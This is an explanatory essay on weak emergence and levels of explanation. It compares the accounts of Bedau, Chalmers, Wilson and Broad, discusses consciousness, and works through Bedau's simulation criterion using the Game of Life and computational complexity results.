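# Weak emergence and levels of explanation: how one event can have several correct explanations

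## What does it mean to explain one event at several levels?

Weak emergence is the view that the properties of a complex whole arise from its parts and the rules that govern them, with nothing added, even when the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. On this view, a tornado is only air, water and debris in motion. Yet a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* uses to introduce the subject. Weak emergence therefore goes together with the claim that one event can have several correct explanations, each in its own vocabulary. Philosophers say that such explanations lie at different levels.

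In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of papers on the topic, Robertson and Wilson (2024) give the example of a bushfire. Suppose investigators are considering a lightning strike and a discarded match as causes. Evidence for one counts against the other, because it is very unlikely that both started the fire. If a climate scientist then explains the fire by the effects of climate change on extreme weather, this doesn't count against the lightning explanation. Lightning explains the fire at the level of weather, and climate change explains it at the level of climate. A person who grasps both explanations understands the fire better than a person who grasps only one.

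The lightning and the match compete because either could have ignited the fire and one source is enough. If lightning ignited it, there is nothing left for the match to explain. Climate change plays a different role, affecting how often the land is hot and dry enough for a strike to become a bushfire. Robertson and Wilson state this contrast as a tendency, and it is only a tendency. A spark and a dry week are both facts about weather, yet they can explain a fire together. Two explanations can therefore be compatible without being at different levels. The example supports the more modest claim that having one correct explanation of an event is no reason to reject a second.

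A third way to explain the fire is, in principle, to describe every molecule in the storm cloud, the air and the grass, and follow their motions until the grass burned. Climate change was a factor besides the lightning, but the molecular account doesn't add another factor, because the lightning strike is one of the things it describes in different terms. If any of these explanations could make the others redundant, it would be this one.

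Robertson and Wilson sort all the candidate answers to a "why" question into classes, and answers in the same class are at the same level. Some classes may contain no correct answer. They also describe a child who asks why something happened, hears an answer, and asks the same question again. Repeating the answer more slowly does not help, because she understood it and wants an explanation at another level. Philosophers disagree about what puts two answers at the same level, and a few would drop the notion of levels altogether.

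### The basic vocabulary

The explanandum is the fact that an explanation has to account for. When a driver asks a mechanic why the car will not start, the explanandum is the car's failure to start. The explanandum needs to be stated exactly, because a phrase like "the fire" can refer to several facts: that a fire began, that it began on Tuesday, or that it spread as far as the town.

A level is a way of describing a system with its own vocabulary and regularities. In his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Christian List defines it as a system of concepts and categories through which one might describe or explain the world. When a learner stalls a car, the driving instructor explains the stall by the learner's nerves, and the mechanic explains it by engine speed and load.

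"Micro" and "macro" are relative terms for the lower and higher of two levels being compared. A football team is macro relative to its players and micro relative to its league. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, makes the same point with a living cell, which is macro to a biochemist who studies its molecules and micro to a physiologist who studies the whole organism. Levels also don't have to form a single sequence. List observes that biology and geology may both be higher than physics, while neither is higher than the other.

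Coarse-graining is a rule that assigns each micro state to a macro state and discards the remaining detail. A red die and a blue die thrown together have 36 possible results, but many board games use only the total, which runs from 2 to 12. The rule "add the two numbers" sorts these 36 micro states into 11 macro states, and a player who knows only the total cannot tell a red 3 and blue 4 from a red 2 and blue 5.

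Supervenience means that the macro facts cannot differ unless the micro facts differ. The total of the dice cannot change unless at least one die changes, though both dice can change while the total stays at seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. But it will sell for much less, because the price depends on who painted the picture. The micro facts that fix the price therefore include facts about the past and about other people. When philosophers say that the micro facts fix the macro facts, they often need to include micro facts from beyond the object itself.

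Multiple realisation means that many micro arrangements can produce the same macro property. For example, six different throws of two dice add up to seven. The usual example in the philosophy of mind is a headache. Two people can have the same kind of headache while the precise states of their neurons differ.

List expresses these relations mathematically. Let Ω be the set of all lower-level possibilities and Ω′ the set of all higher-level ones. Supervenience is then a function σ: Ω → Ω′, which assigns each lower-level possibility exactly one higher-level possibility. He requires the function to reach every member of Ω′, so every higher-level possibility has at least one lower-level possibility that realises it. Multiple realisation occurs when σ sends two or more lower-level possibilities to the same higher-level one. For the dice, σ(3, 4) = σ(2, 5) = 7, whereas only the throw (1, 1) gives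 2. List leaves multiple realisation out of the definition of supervenience because supervenience can hold without it. For instance, the surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume, but each area corresponds to just one volume.

Any rule for throwing away detail yields a coarse-graining, even if the result is useless. Rounding a measurement to fewer decimal places, for example, gives a coarser description, but we usually learn nothing from it. Robertson and Wilson therefore require a level of explanation to open up a distinct class of explanatory questions. In a board game, the total of the dice meets this requirement because it explains why a piece moved seven squares. The difference between the dice is just as easy to calculate but explains nothing in that game.

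### Three claims inside the word "reduction"

The claim that the macro "reduces" to the micro may be about existence, causes, or explanation. The claim about existence is that macro things consist of micro things. The claim about causes is that macro causes consist of micro causes, so that whatever a macro thing does, its parts do by acting together. The claim about explanation is that micro explanations can replace macro ones without loss. Bedau argues that some of these claims can be true without the others. In weak emergence, he argues, the first two are true and the third is false.

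His everyday example is a transit strike. Commuters drive instead, the roads jam, and everyone in an office arrives late. The jam consists of cars, and its power to make people late consists in each car's power to block the one behind it. Reduction holds so far, and there is no need to suppose that the jam exerts any extra force.

Each commuter sat behind particular cars, and each of those cars had its own history that morning: when it left home, which turns it took, and what was in front of it. Together, these histories explain why everyone was late. But everyone would still have been late if other cars had been on the road, or the same cars in a different order, because the strike had pushed the density of traffic above a critical level. The explanation by density includes this fact, which the collected histories leave out, and it remains true across a wide range of mornings that differ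 car by car.

A traffic jam has a macro explanation because it is an instance of a regularity that would have held whatever the details. That regularity is a fact about roads and cars, so the explanation is more than a convenience for people who cannot keep track of thousands of cars. Bedau grants that macro explanations are sometimes only a convenience. If ten colleagues are late on the same day for ten unrelated reasons, such as a burst pipe or a lost key, "the whole office was late" is a true macro description, but the only explanations are the ten separate ones.

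A reductionist could reply that someone could work through thousands of alternative mornings, car by car, and find a jam in nearly all of them. We could then learn from the micro rules, too, that the details made no difference. This seems right, so the conclusion must be narrower. The actual micro history alone cannot replace the macro explanation, but the micro rules, applied to many possible histories, might recover what the actual history omits. Recovering it would still require macro categories, because someone would have to sort the mornings into jammed and clear and then notice that density separates them.

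Everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on what else a person wants reduction to deliver. List uses a strict standard, on which one level reduces to another when a translation turns every sentence of the higher-level language into an equivalent sentence of the lower-level one and preserves logical relations such as negation and consistency. Reduction in this sense implies supervenience. If there is such a translation, the micro facts determine whether each translated sentence is true, and therefore whether each macro sentence is true, so two worlds with the same micro facts must have the same macro facts. List denies that supervenience implies reduction. The positions of the cars determine whether there is a traffic jam, but a translation of "traffic jam" into positions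 of cars would be an open-ended list of arrangements with little in common except that they are all jams.

### Where the puzzle comes from

The modern discussion goes back to John Stuart Mill's *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), which separated effects that add up from effects that do not. A push to the north and a push to the east together carry a body to the same place as they would one after the other, whereas water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its most developed early form in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He wrote that someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave from its construction and the general laws of mechanics, but that, so far as anyone then knew, people could learn the chemical properties of silver chloride only by studying samples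 of it. He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations.

Interest in emergence faded in the following decades and revived from the 1970s, when scientists began to study complex systems, in which many simple parts interact. The usual account of the decline, from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, is that quantum mechanics refuted the emergentists by explaining chemistry in terms of physics. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no writer of the period who treated quantum theory as a serious threat to emergence, and several who thought it supported emergence. They also found many philosophers who attacked emergence as incoherent or obscure.

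Broad accepted that silver and chlorine, combined in the right way, completely determine the properties of silver chloride. He thought chemistry still needs its own explanations because he doubted that anyone could deduce those properties from the elements. In weak emergence, unlike strong emergence, the micro facts and rules are enough, in principle, to derive the macro facts, so someone who accepts weak emergence needs a different reason for macro explanations.

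Robertson and Wilson describe the difficulty as a balancing act. Higher levels must depend on lower ones, because otherwise the connections between the sciences would be a mystery, but they must also be independent enough to count as levels. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who spent much of his career defending psychology's independence from physics, admitted in 1998 that he could not say why there is anything except physics, and that he didn't "even know how to think about why."

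The bushfire raises the same difficulty of why the micro explanation is not the only correct one if the micro facts determine everything. The molecules determine whether lightning struck, whether the grass was dry and, over enough years and enough of the globe, what the climate was. An account of their motions would omit no physical step between the storm and the flames.

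## How does weak emergence differ from strong emergence?

Bedau states this difficulty in general terms. An emergent phenomenon must both depend on the processes beneath it and be autonomous from them, which he compares to viewing something as transparent and opaque at once. But "dependent" and "autonomous" are vague, and something can be both in different respects. A student can depend on her parents for money and be independent of them in her politics. A theory of emergence therefore has to state in what respect a whole depends on its parts and in what respect it does not. Bedau groups the main answers into nominal, weak and strong emergence.

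### Nominal, weak and strong

A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but no single part can. A cup of water is fluid, for example, but a single water molecule is not the kind of thing that could be fluid. The fluidity depends on the molecules because they make up the water, and it is autonomous only in the sense that no single molecule has it. In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines emergence in general by this sort of novelty. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon atoms, yet diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black. Other writers add that an emergent property must be unpredictable or irreducible, but McKenzie thinks nobody has established that novelty requires either.

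Nominal emergence reconciles the two demands easily, but it applies to almost everything. No single point has a shape, so being a circle is a nominally emergent property of a set of points. Yet anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can infer at once that they form a circle. Philosophers call a property "resultant" when it follows from the parts this easily. The philosopher David Chalmers objects in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that, on such a broad definition, filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties.

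Weak emergence adds the condition that the parts produce the whole in a complicated way. What each part does depends on what its neighbours are doing, and these influences multiply until the behaviour of the whole has no simple explanation in terms of the parts. Bedau makes the condition exact by requiring that the behaviour can be derived only by simulating it. As with the traffic jam, the whole depends on its parts both for its existence and causally, and is autonomous only in how it is explained.

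Strong emergence adds the condition that the whole has causal powers that do not consist in the powers of its parts acting together. A strongly emergent brain, for example, would do something beyond everything its neurons do to one another. This extra power would still supervene on the neurons, since the same arrangement of neurons would always bring the same power, but the neurons' own powers would not explain it.

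In Bedau's scheme, no power can be both weakly and strongly emergent, because a system's parts explain its weakly emergent powers but not its strongly emergent ones. The names are a little misleading because they suggest two points on one scale. If a weather system became harder to calculate, we would need a bigger computer, but the system would still be weakly emergent.

### Three meanings of "weak emergence"

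Chalmers uses the same pair of terms with different definitions. He calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles of the lower-level domain, and strongly emergent when those truths cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths in that domain. His example of weak emergence is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally. Someone who had only read the rule would probably not expect gliders, but could deduce them from the rule and the starting pattern.

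Whether something is unexpected depends on the observer. Chalmers accepts this in a note from his student days, attached to the paper, and calls emergence a psychological property. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, rejects this dependence. For him, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if no derivation shorter than a simulation exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. A being with far more computing power than ours would still have to run the simulation, though it would finish sooner.

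Jessica Wilson (not the Wilson of Robertson and Wilson) uses "weak emergence" in a third sense. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) defines it as a relation between features of the world, by comparing the causal powers of a macro feature with those of its micro base. The relation is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything in nature depends completely on the physical. Her definition does not refer to anyone's surprise or difficulty in calculating.

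A single glider can be weakly emergent under one of these definitions but not another. Chalmers counts it as weakly emergent because it is unexpected. Bedau points out that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after watching it for a few steps we can derive its behaviour indefinitely far ahead. Its later positions on an otherwise empty grid therefore fail his test, although he finds plenty of other patterns in the Game of Life that pass it. Wilson thinks gliders may well be weakly emergent in her sense, but she denies that being hard to derive could establish this. A reductionist can admit that a pattern is very hard to derive and still insist that it is identical to some complicated arrangement of cells.

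Whether a claim about weak emergence is true therefore depends on which meaning it uses. Emergence in the sense of surprise disappears as we learn more, because people get used to gliders, but emergence in the other two senses does not. The claim that even an ideal calculator could find no short cut relies on Bedau's meaning, and the claim that a macro property is real, distinct from its base and able to cause things in its own right relies on Wilson's. A common mistake is to start from one meaning and finish with another, for instance by arguing that a flock must be something more than its birds because nobody could have predicted its shape. All three writers agree, however, that weak emergence requires no new fundamental law of nature.

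### New laws without new ingredients

The claim that a whole is its parts "with nothing added" could mean that it contains no extra ingredient or that it obeys no extra law. In *The mind and its place in nature*, Broad distinguishes these meanings by describing three theories of why living bodies behave so differently from lifeless matter. According to one theory, a living body contains a special component that lifeless things lack. According to the emergent theory, it contains only ordinary chemicals, but chemicals in that arrangement follow a law that we could not have learned by studying them elsewhere. According to the mechanistic theory, the laws we can learn elsewhere are enough to explain how living bodies behave.

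Denying that there is a separate substance rules out the special component and Descartes's immaterial soul, but it leaves both of Broad's other theories open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, the early British emergentists held that the world consists of one kind of stuff, matter, which has new and irreducible properties at higher levels of organisation. Someone can therefore agree that a human being consists entirely of atoms and still accept strong emergence.

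Broad used the example of two taps to explain how a whole can consist entirely of its parts and still not be predictable from them. Even if we know how much water each tap delivers per minute when it runs alone, it doesn't follow logically that together they will deliver the sum, because if they share a pipe, each may run more slowly. To predict any whole, we need to know how its parts behave separately and how their effects combine. In mechanics, one rule of combination, vector addition of forces, has worked for every kind of whole, which is why Broad's clock is predictable. He knew of no such general rule in chemistry, so he called the law behind silver chloride "unique and ultimate" as far as anyone knew, meaning that it was not a special case of a more general law.

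Broad called a law of this type trans-ordinal, because it connects wholes of one order with parts from the order below. He contrasted it with intra-ordinal laws, which connect properties within one order. For example, if the power to reproduce is emergent, the law that bodies with a certain chemical make-up can reproduce is trans-ordinal. A law connecting reproduction with another emergent property of living things would then be intra-ordinal.

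Chalmers argues that if some phenomenon doesn't follow from the complete physical facts and laws, we have to add a fundamental law that links the physical facts to it. The phenomenon would still supervene on the physical facts, but only because of that extra law. A world with the same particles but without the law would lack the phenomenon. The total of two dice doesn't depend on such a law, since no change in the laws of nature could make a three and a four add up to eight.

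A law of this sort could make particles inside certain complex wholes depart from the paths that the laws for particles predict. Causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, would then be false. Chalmers knows of no clear example. He thinks the most likely place to find one is quantum mechanics, on interpretations in which one equation governs a system until somebody measures it and a different rule then applies. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement, but it would probably have to be something high-level.

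The extra law could instead attach a new quality to certain arrangements of particles without changing any particle's predicted path. This would be strong emergence by Chalmers's definition, because the quality could not be deduced from physics, but not by Bedau's or Wilson's, which require new causal powers. Evidence that particles always obey the laws of physics therefore counts against strong emergence in Bedau's and Wilson's sense, but it can't rule out everything that fits Chalmers's definition.

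### Is strong emergence scientifically idle?

Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible, but he finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and thinks science has no use for it. In 1997 he noted that its recent defenders all cited as evidence the same papers by Michael Polanyi on embryonic cells and Roger Sperry on consciousness, most of them about twenty-five years old. A thriving research programme would have produced more evidence than this. More generally, he objects that a strongly emergent power has no explanation in terms of anything else, so science could at most use it as a starting point.

 

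The general objection seems weaker than the historical one. Every fundamental law is a starting point, and we don't call the laws of electromagnetism useless for that reason. Broad had already pointed out that once we discover a trans-ordinal law, we can use it like any other law to suggest experiments, make predictions and control things.

Wilson adds a precedent from physics. When measurements of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, seemed to violate conservation laws, physicists posited a new fundamental force, the weak nuclear interaction. A nucleus has parts, so physicists were evidently willing to posit a new force for a complex thing. Similar experiments could in principle reveal a force that appears only in living bodies or brains. Such a force wouldn't contradict an equation like F = ma, which relates force to acceleration without listing the forces that exist. The precedent is imperfect,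 because muons, which have no parts, also decay through the weak interaction. But it shows that strong emergence is open to experimental test.

So far, tests have not supported strong emergence. McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for strongly emergent powers. Wilson thinks this is overstated but agrees that there is little support for them outside the mental domain. Broad's best example stopped supporting strong emergence when quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a few philosophers of chemistry have since revived the debate. Robin Hendry argues that the quantum description of a molecule's constituents may not determine its structure, since some molecules have the same constituents but different structures. Eric Scerri replies that a molecule's interaction with its surroundings may settle the matter.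 The dispute continues, but uncertainty about whether structure can be derived from quantum mechanics is much weaker evidence for strong emergence than a measured departure from known laws would be.

### Consciousness as the disputed case

Chalmers accepts most of this. He believes that an ideal reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. But he thinks the facts about consciousness have to be given separately, because consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence.

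He gives two reasons. First, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Second, a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious seems to involve no contradiction. If both points are right, the facts about consciousness don't follow from the physical facts. Chalmers still thinks that duplicating a person's brain state would duplicate her experience, but he attributes this to a fundamental law connecting the two, much like Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

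Broad had argued similarly about colour. We can describe a motion that nobody has seen by giving its direction and speed, but a person who had never seen blue could not form the concept of it by thinking about other colours. Even if we knew in general which vibrations go with which colours, we could not predict that some new vibration would go with sky-blue. Broad allowed that breathing might turn out to have a mechanistic explanation, but he thought the laws connecting vibrations with colours never could.

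Wilson answers the first of Chalmers's reasons by denying that the scientist knows every physical fact. If physicalism is true, seeing red is itself a physical state, and there may be facts about it that a person can know only by being in it. Wilson also doubts that conceiving of the world without consciousness shows that it is possible. She would decide what is possible by asking which view gives the best overall explanation, and she thinks it far from clear that this method would count such a world as possible.

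In her first answer, she concedes that no textbook would let the scientist deduce what red looks like. Whether this makes consciousness strongly emergent depends on what we count as a physical fact. If physical facts are the ones a textbook could state, then consciousness meets Chalmers's definition, though a physicalist will deny that explaining why requires a new law. If physical facts also include those a person can learn only by having the experience, the scientist's failure shows just that her knowledge was incomplete.

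Bedau leaves open whether consciousness is strongly emergent. He writes that it still resists explanation in terms of the brain's parts, which might reflect either our ignorance or strong emergence. The history of chemistry is a reason to suspect ignorance. Chalmers replies that the cases differ, because we could work out where all the molecules are from a complete map of the atoms, even if we could not derive the laws of chemistry. He thinks we could not work out what a person feels from a complete map of their brain in the same way.

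His view also has a difficulty. If conscious experience changes how particles in the brain move, there should be departures from the known laws of physics, but nobody has found any. If it doesn't change how they move, then the way a toothache feels doesn't help cause anyone to complain about it, or even to believe they have one.

Some philosophers also doubt that a strongly emergent mind could belong to a body. A body's edges are vague, since there is no exact moment when a breath of air becomes part of it. A fundamental law presumably would not apply to something with vague edges, so they conclude that the law must attach experience to a nonphysical subject without them. Timothy O'Connor, who defends strong emergence, has replied to this argument. Others who accept a separate subject call their position "non-Cartesian" dualism, because the subject would still depend on the body to exist.

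## What does it mean that a pattern can be derived only by simulation?

Under Bedau's test, stated in 1997 and reworded slightly in 2002, a macro property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from all the system's micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the rule for how the parts change, along with the state and position of every part at the start. They also include any arrivals to or departures from the system, and the outcomes of any chance events. To simulate the system, we apply the rule to every part, apply it again to the result, and continue until we reach the moment we want to know about.

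A short cut gives a system's state at a later time without working out every state before it. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi 2022) illustrates the difference with bacteria that divide once per generation and never die. A simulation that starts from one bacterium and adds a new one for every bacterium already present needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, or 1,048,575 for twenty generations. Doubling the total each generation takes only twenty steps, and calculating 2ⁿ directly takes about five multiplications. The size of the colony is therefore not weakly emergent, however large it grows.

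The "Laplacian supercalculator" that Bedau imagines would complete each step faster than our computers do, but it could not reduce the number of steps in the shortest derivation. A property also isn't weakly emergent just because nobody has found a short cut. If someone discovered a formula that predicted a system's behaviour without simulation, we would learn that the behaviour had never been weakly emergent.

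### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It is a cellular automaton, meaning a grid of cells that all change together, in discrete steps, by one local rule. The grid is infinite, and each cell is either "alive" or "dead", which are just names for two states. A cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The whole rule is:

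- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.
- A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

We can work out by hand how some patterns will behave. A block is a square of four living cells. Each has the other three as neighbours, so all four survive. Every dead cell around the block touches at most two living cells, so no new cell appears, and the block never changes. Players call any such pattern a still life.

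A blinker is a row of three living cells. The two end cells have one living neighbour each and die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three living cells, so both become alive. The row becomes a column, and by the same reasoning the column turns back into a row at the next step.

The glider has five cells. Here is one full cycle, with O for a living cell and a dot for a dead one:

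```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

At step 0, the top cell and the bottom-left cell have one living neighbour each, so they die. The other three living cells have two or three, so they survive. The only two dead cells with exactly three living neighbours are at the left of the second row and below the middle of the bottom row. Both become alive, which gives the pattern at step 1. In each later step, two cells again die and two appear. By step 4, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right.

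A glider gun is a larger pattern that returns to its starting state at regular intervals and releases a new glider each time. One of Bedau's examples releases a glider every 46 steps. Each glider adds five living cells and nothing stops it, so the number of living cells grows without limit. Patterns called eaters destroy any glider that hits them. People have built logic gates in Life from guns and eaters, using streams of gliders as signals, and Conway proved that such gates can make up a general-purpose computer.

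### Five cells and 1,103 steps

The R-pentomino also has five cells:

```
.OO
OO.
.O.
```

The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down, while every other connected shape with fewer than six cells does so within ten, according to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*. Its population gives little hint of how it will develop. OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life* lists the first ten counts as 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18 and 11. At step 69 the pattern releases a glider, the first anyone observed. Between steps 774 and 791 it contains a "queen bee", which later led to the first glider gun. A group at MIT briefly saw the queen bee on a computer display but weren't sure what they had seen.

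Bedau asks whether the R-pentomino grows forever and says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. The pattern settles into eight blocks, six gliders, four beehives, four blinkers, a boat, a loaf and a ship, 116 cells in all. (Beehives, boats, loaves and ships are still lifes.) Bedau describes the result as still lifes and blinkers that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells, but this leaves out the gliders. Because the gliders keep moving outwards, the pattern spreads over an ever larger area even though its population stays at 116.

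He contrasts Life with two automata that have simpler rules. In All Life, every cell is alive at the next step, whatever came before. In Spreading Life, a dead cell becomes alive if at least one neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. Under both rules, we can calculate a later state without working through the steps before it. In Spreading Life, a cell is alive after t steps if and only if a chess king could reach it in t moves or fewer from a cell that was alive at the start. For the R-pentomino, this gives a population of (2t + 3)² − 4 after t steps, which is 4,879,677 living cells after 1,103 steps.

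The parts determine the whole in the same way in all three automata. Every pattern consists only of cells, and each cell responds only to its own state and those of its neighbours. We therefore can't tell from the presence or absence of a short cut whether Life contains some extra ingredient that Spreading Life lacks.

### Simulation as a matter of degree

How clear the definition is depends on what "simulation" means. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* notes that Baker (2010) takes it to mean applying the update rule one time step after another. On this reading, simulation alone cannot establish that the R-pentomino has stopped growing. A run of 1,103 steps shows which cells are alive at step 1,103, but not which will be alive at step 5,000. Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* explains what else we need to recognise, which is that everything left is stable, oscillates, or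 is a glider that will never collide with anything. This reasoning is a short proof, much like the one for the block.

Bedau could reply that his definition requires every derivation to include a simulation but allows other reasoning too. However, deriving the glider's path also takes a four-step simulation, followed by a short proof that the cycle repeats, and Bedau doesn't want to count the glider's later positions as weakly emergent. If the derivations for the glider and the R-pentomino both mix simulation with proof, the difference seems to be that the first needs four simulated steps and the second needs 1,103.

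Hovda (2008) accepts this consequence and treats emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. Bedau also allows for degrees, although he keeps "only by simulation" as the central case. However, Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Hovda himself concedes the amount may depend on the formal language we use to describe the system and on what we count as one step. For example, if the language had a basic rule for moving whole gliders, we could derive a glider's flight without updating any cells. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the measure partly reflects our own choices, so we cannot use it to determine how emergent a phenomenon is in itself.

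This criticism is strongest when we want a single number for a single pattern. Many differences in counting stop mattering if we use only languages that state just the cell rule, and ask how the work grows as we predict further ahead. For example, counting each cell update as ten operations makes every simulation ten times longer, but it doesn't give us a formula that lets us skip the steps.

### Should random states count?

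Berenstain worries instead that Bedau's definition includes too much. If Life starts from a random scatter of cells, many later states will also be a jumble. Deriving such a state exactly takes a simulation, so the state counts as weakly emergent even though it contains no pattern anyone would want to explain. She therefore adds the condition that a macro state must be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list is enough to reconstruct it. A row of a thousand living cells is compressible because "a thousand living cells" describes it completely, whereas a completely random row has no description shorter than the list.

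Berenstain says that this condition is easy to meet and excludes only pure randomness. The condition may exclude even less than she wants. She notes that a grid with more white cells than black ones is always compressible, because a description can use the imbalance. But a random scatter in which one cell in five is alive is compressible for the same reason. The debris in a game of Life is usually sparse, so most of it would meet the condition.

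A second problem comes from Berenstain's measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The R-pentomino at step 500 looks disordered, but a very short program can produce it by starting with the original five cells and applying the rule 500 times. Any large state that grows from a small pattern in a modest number of steps is compressible in the same way. To exclude disordered states like this one, Berenstain has to rely more on another condition, that a real pattern lets us predict cases we haven't yet observed. She takes this condition from the debate over the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of patterns.

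### Can anyone prove that there is no short cut?

Bedau admits he knows of no proof that the R-pentomino's fate is derivable only by simulation. He thinks the claim has good empirical support, since people have studied Life for a long time without finding a short cut. This evidence is reasonable, but risky to rely on under his definition. In 3-3 Life, a variant in which a living cell survives only with exactly three living neighbours, patterns quickly collapse into a few still lifes and blinkers, as far as he has observed. He counts the absence of endless growth there as weakly emergent because we learned of the collapse by watching. But if a short proof of the collapse exists, the absence was never weakly emergent, even if nobody finds the proof.

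It is especially hard to prove that a single pattern can be derived only by simulation. A program that prints "1,103" gives the right answer for the R-pentomino at once. We would object that its author already knew the answer, but the program still produces it without simulating anything. Mathematicians avoid this problem by asking about infinitely many cases together, such as every starting pattern or every number of steps.

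In the physicist Stephen Wolfram's terms, a process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with less computation than the process itself uses. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, however, Wolfram neither proves that particular processes are irreducible nor makes clear how to count the computation, so Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several ways to make the idea exact.

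One argument that some patterns can be derived only by simulation uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Because the Game of Life can contain a general-purpose computer, no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. But different methods may still work for large groups of patterns, as they do for blocks and gliders. The halting problem also fits Bedau's definition poorly, because the definition requires facts that can be derived by simulation but not by a short cut, and here simulation can fail too. If a pattern never settles, we can't learn this by running it, because at each step it might still settle later.

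Hervé Zwirn's definition is closer to what Bedau needs. For Zwirn, a process is irreducible if no other method's work grows more slowly than simulation's as we predict further ahead, and if every other method must pass through something close to each intermediate state. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that growth rates only compare methods over the long run. A method whose work grows faster can still finish first over a short period, so this definition doesn't rule out a quicker way to predict the first thousand steps.

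### What complexity theory establishes

Computer scientists have proved theorems about how hard automata are to predict. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, finding the state of one cell t steps from now by direct simulation takes a number of operations proportional to tᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of dimensions. For a two-dimensional automaton like Life this is t³, so predicting twice as far ahead takes eight times as many operations. With enough processors working in parallel, the time is proportional to t, because each step depends on the result of the one before it.

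The running time of a fast parallel method would grow only as a power of the logarithm of t, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of t. P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time, and NC is the class of problems with fast parallel methods. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be converted into it efficiently. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, so P would equal NC.

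Mathematicians usually show that predicting an automaton is P-complete by building logic circuits into its starting pattern, so that predicting a circuit's output cell reveals what the circuit computes. This works in Life because gliders can carry signals between gates. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete. Rule 110 runs on a single row of cells, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours.

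Rules that look alike can differ in how hard they are to predict. In "life without death", cells are born as they are in Life but never die. *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019) lists its prediction problem as P-complete. Spreading Life also never kills a cell, yet a simple formula predicts it. The number of dimensions also matters. In a freezing automaton, cells can change in only one direction, such as from dead to alive. When the cells form a single row, the prediction problem is always in NL, a class inside NC. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) proves that using one of these single-row rules, a majority vote among nearby cells, to build a two-dimensional automaton makes prediction P-complete.

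An automaton's ability to perform every computation is not enough to make it hard to predict. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) describes automata that can carry out any computation, but so inefficiently that their prediction problems are not P-complete, assuming that NL and P differ. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that Rule 110 has no short cuts because it can perform every computation, but that ability alone does not support the conclusion.

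Even P-completeness is weaker than Bedau's "only by simulation". It rules out fast parallel methods only if P and NC differ, which was still unproved in late 2026. It also allows smaller savings. Lattice gases, for example, are automata that imitate moving and colliding particles. Under a further unproved assumption, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* shows that the parallel time needed to predict them must grow at least roughly as fast as the square root of the number of steps. A method that reached this limit would need about a thousand parallel rounds to predict a million steps ahead, ignoring constant factors. P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting patterns, and many others may be easy.

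### Jumping a trillion steps

The Hashlife algorithm, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, shows how easy some patterns are to compute. Tomas Rokicki explains how it works in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. The program divides the grid into squares, then each square into four smaller ones, down to single cells. If the same square occurs in many places, the program stores it only once.

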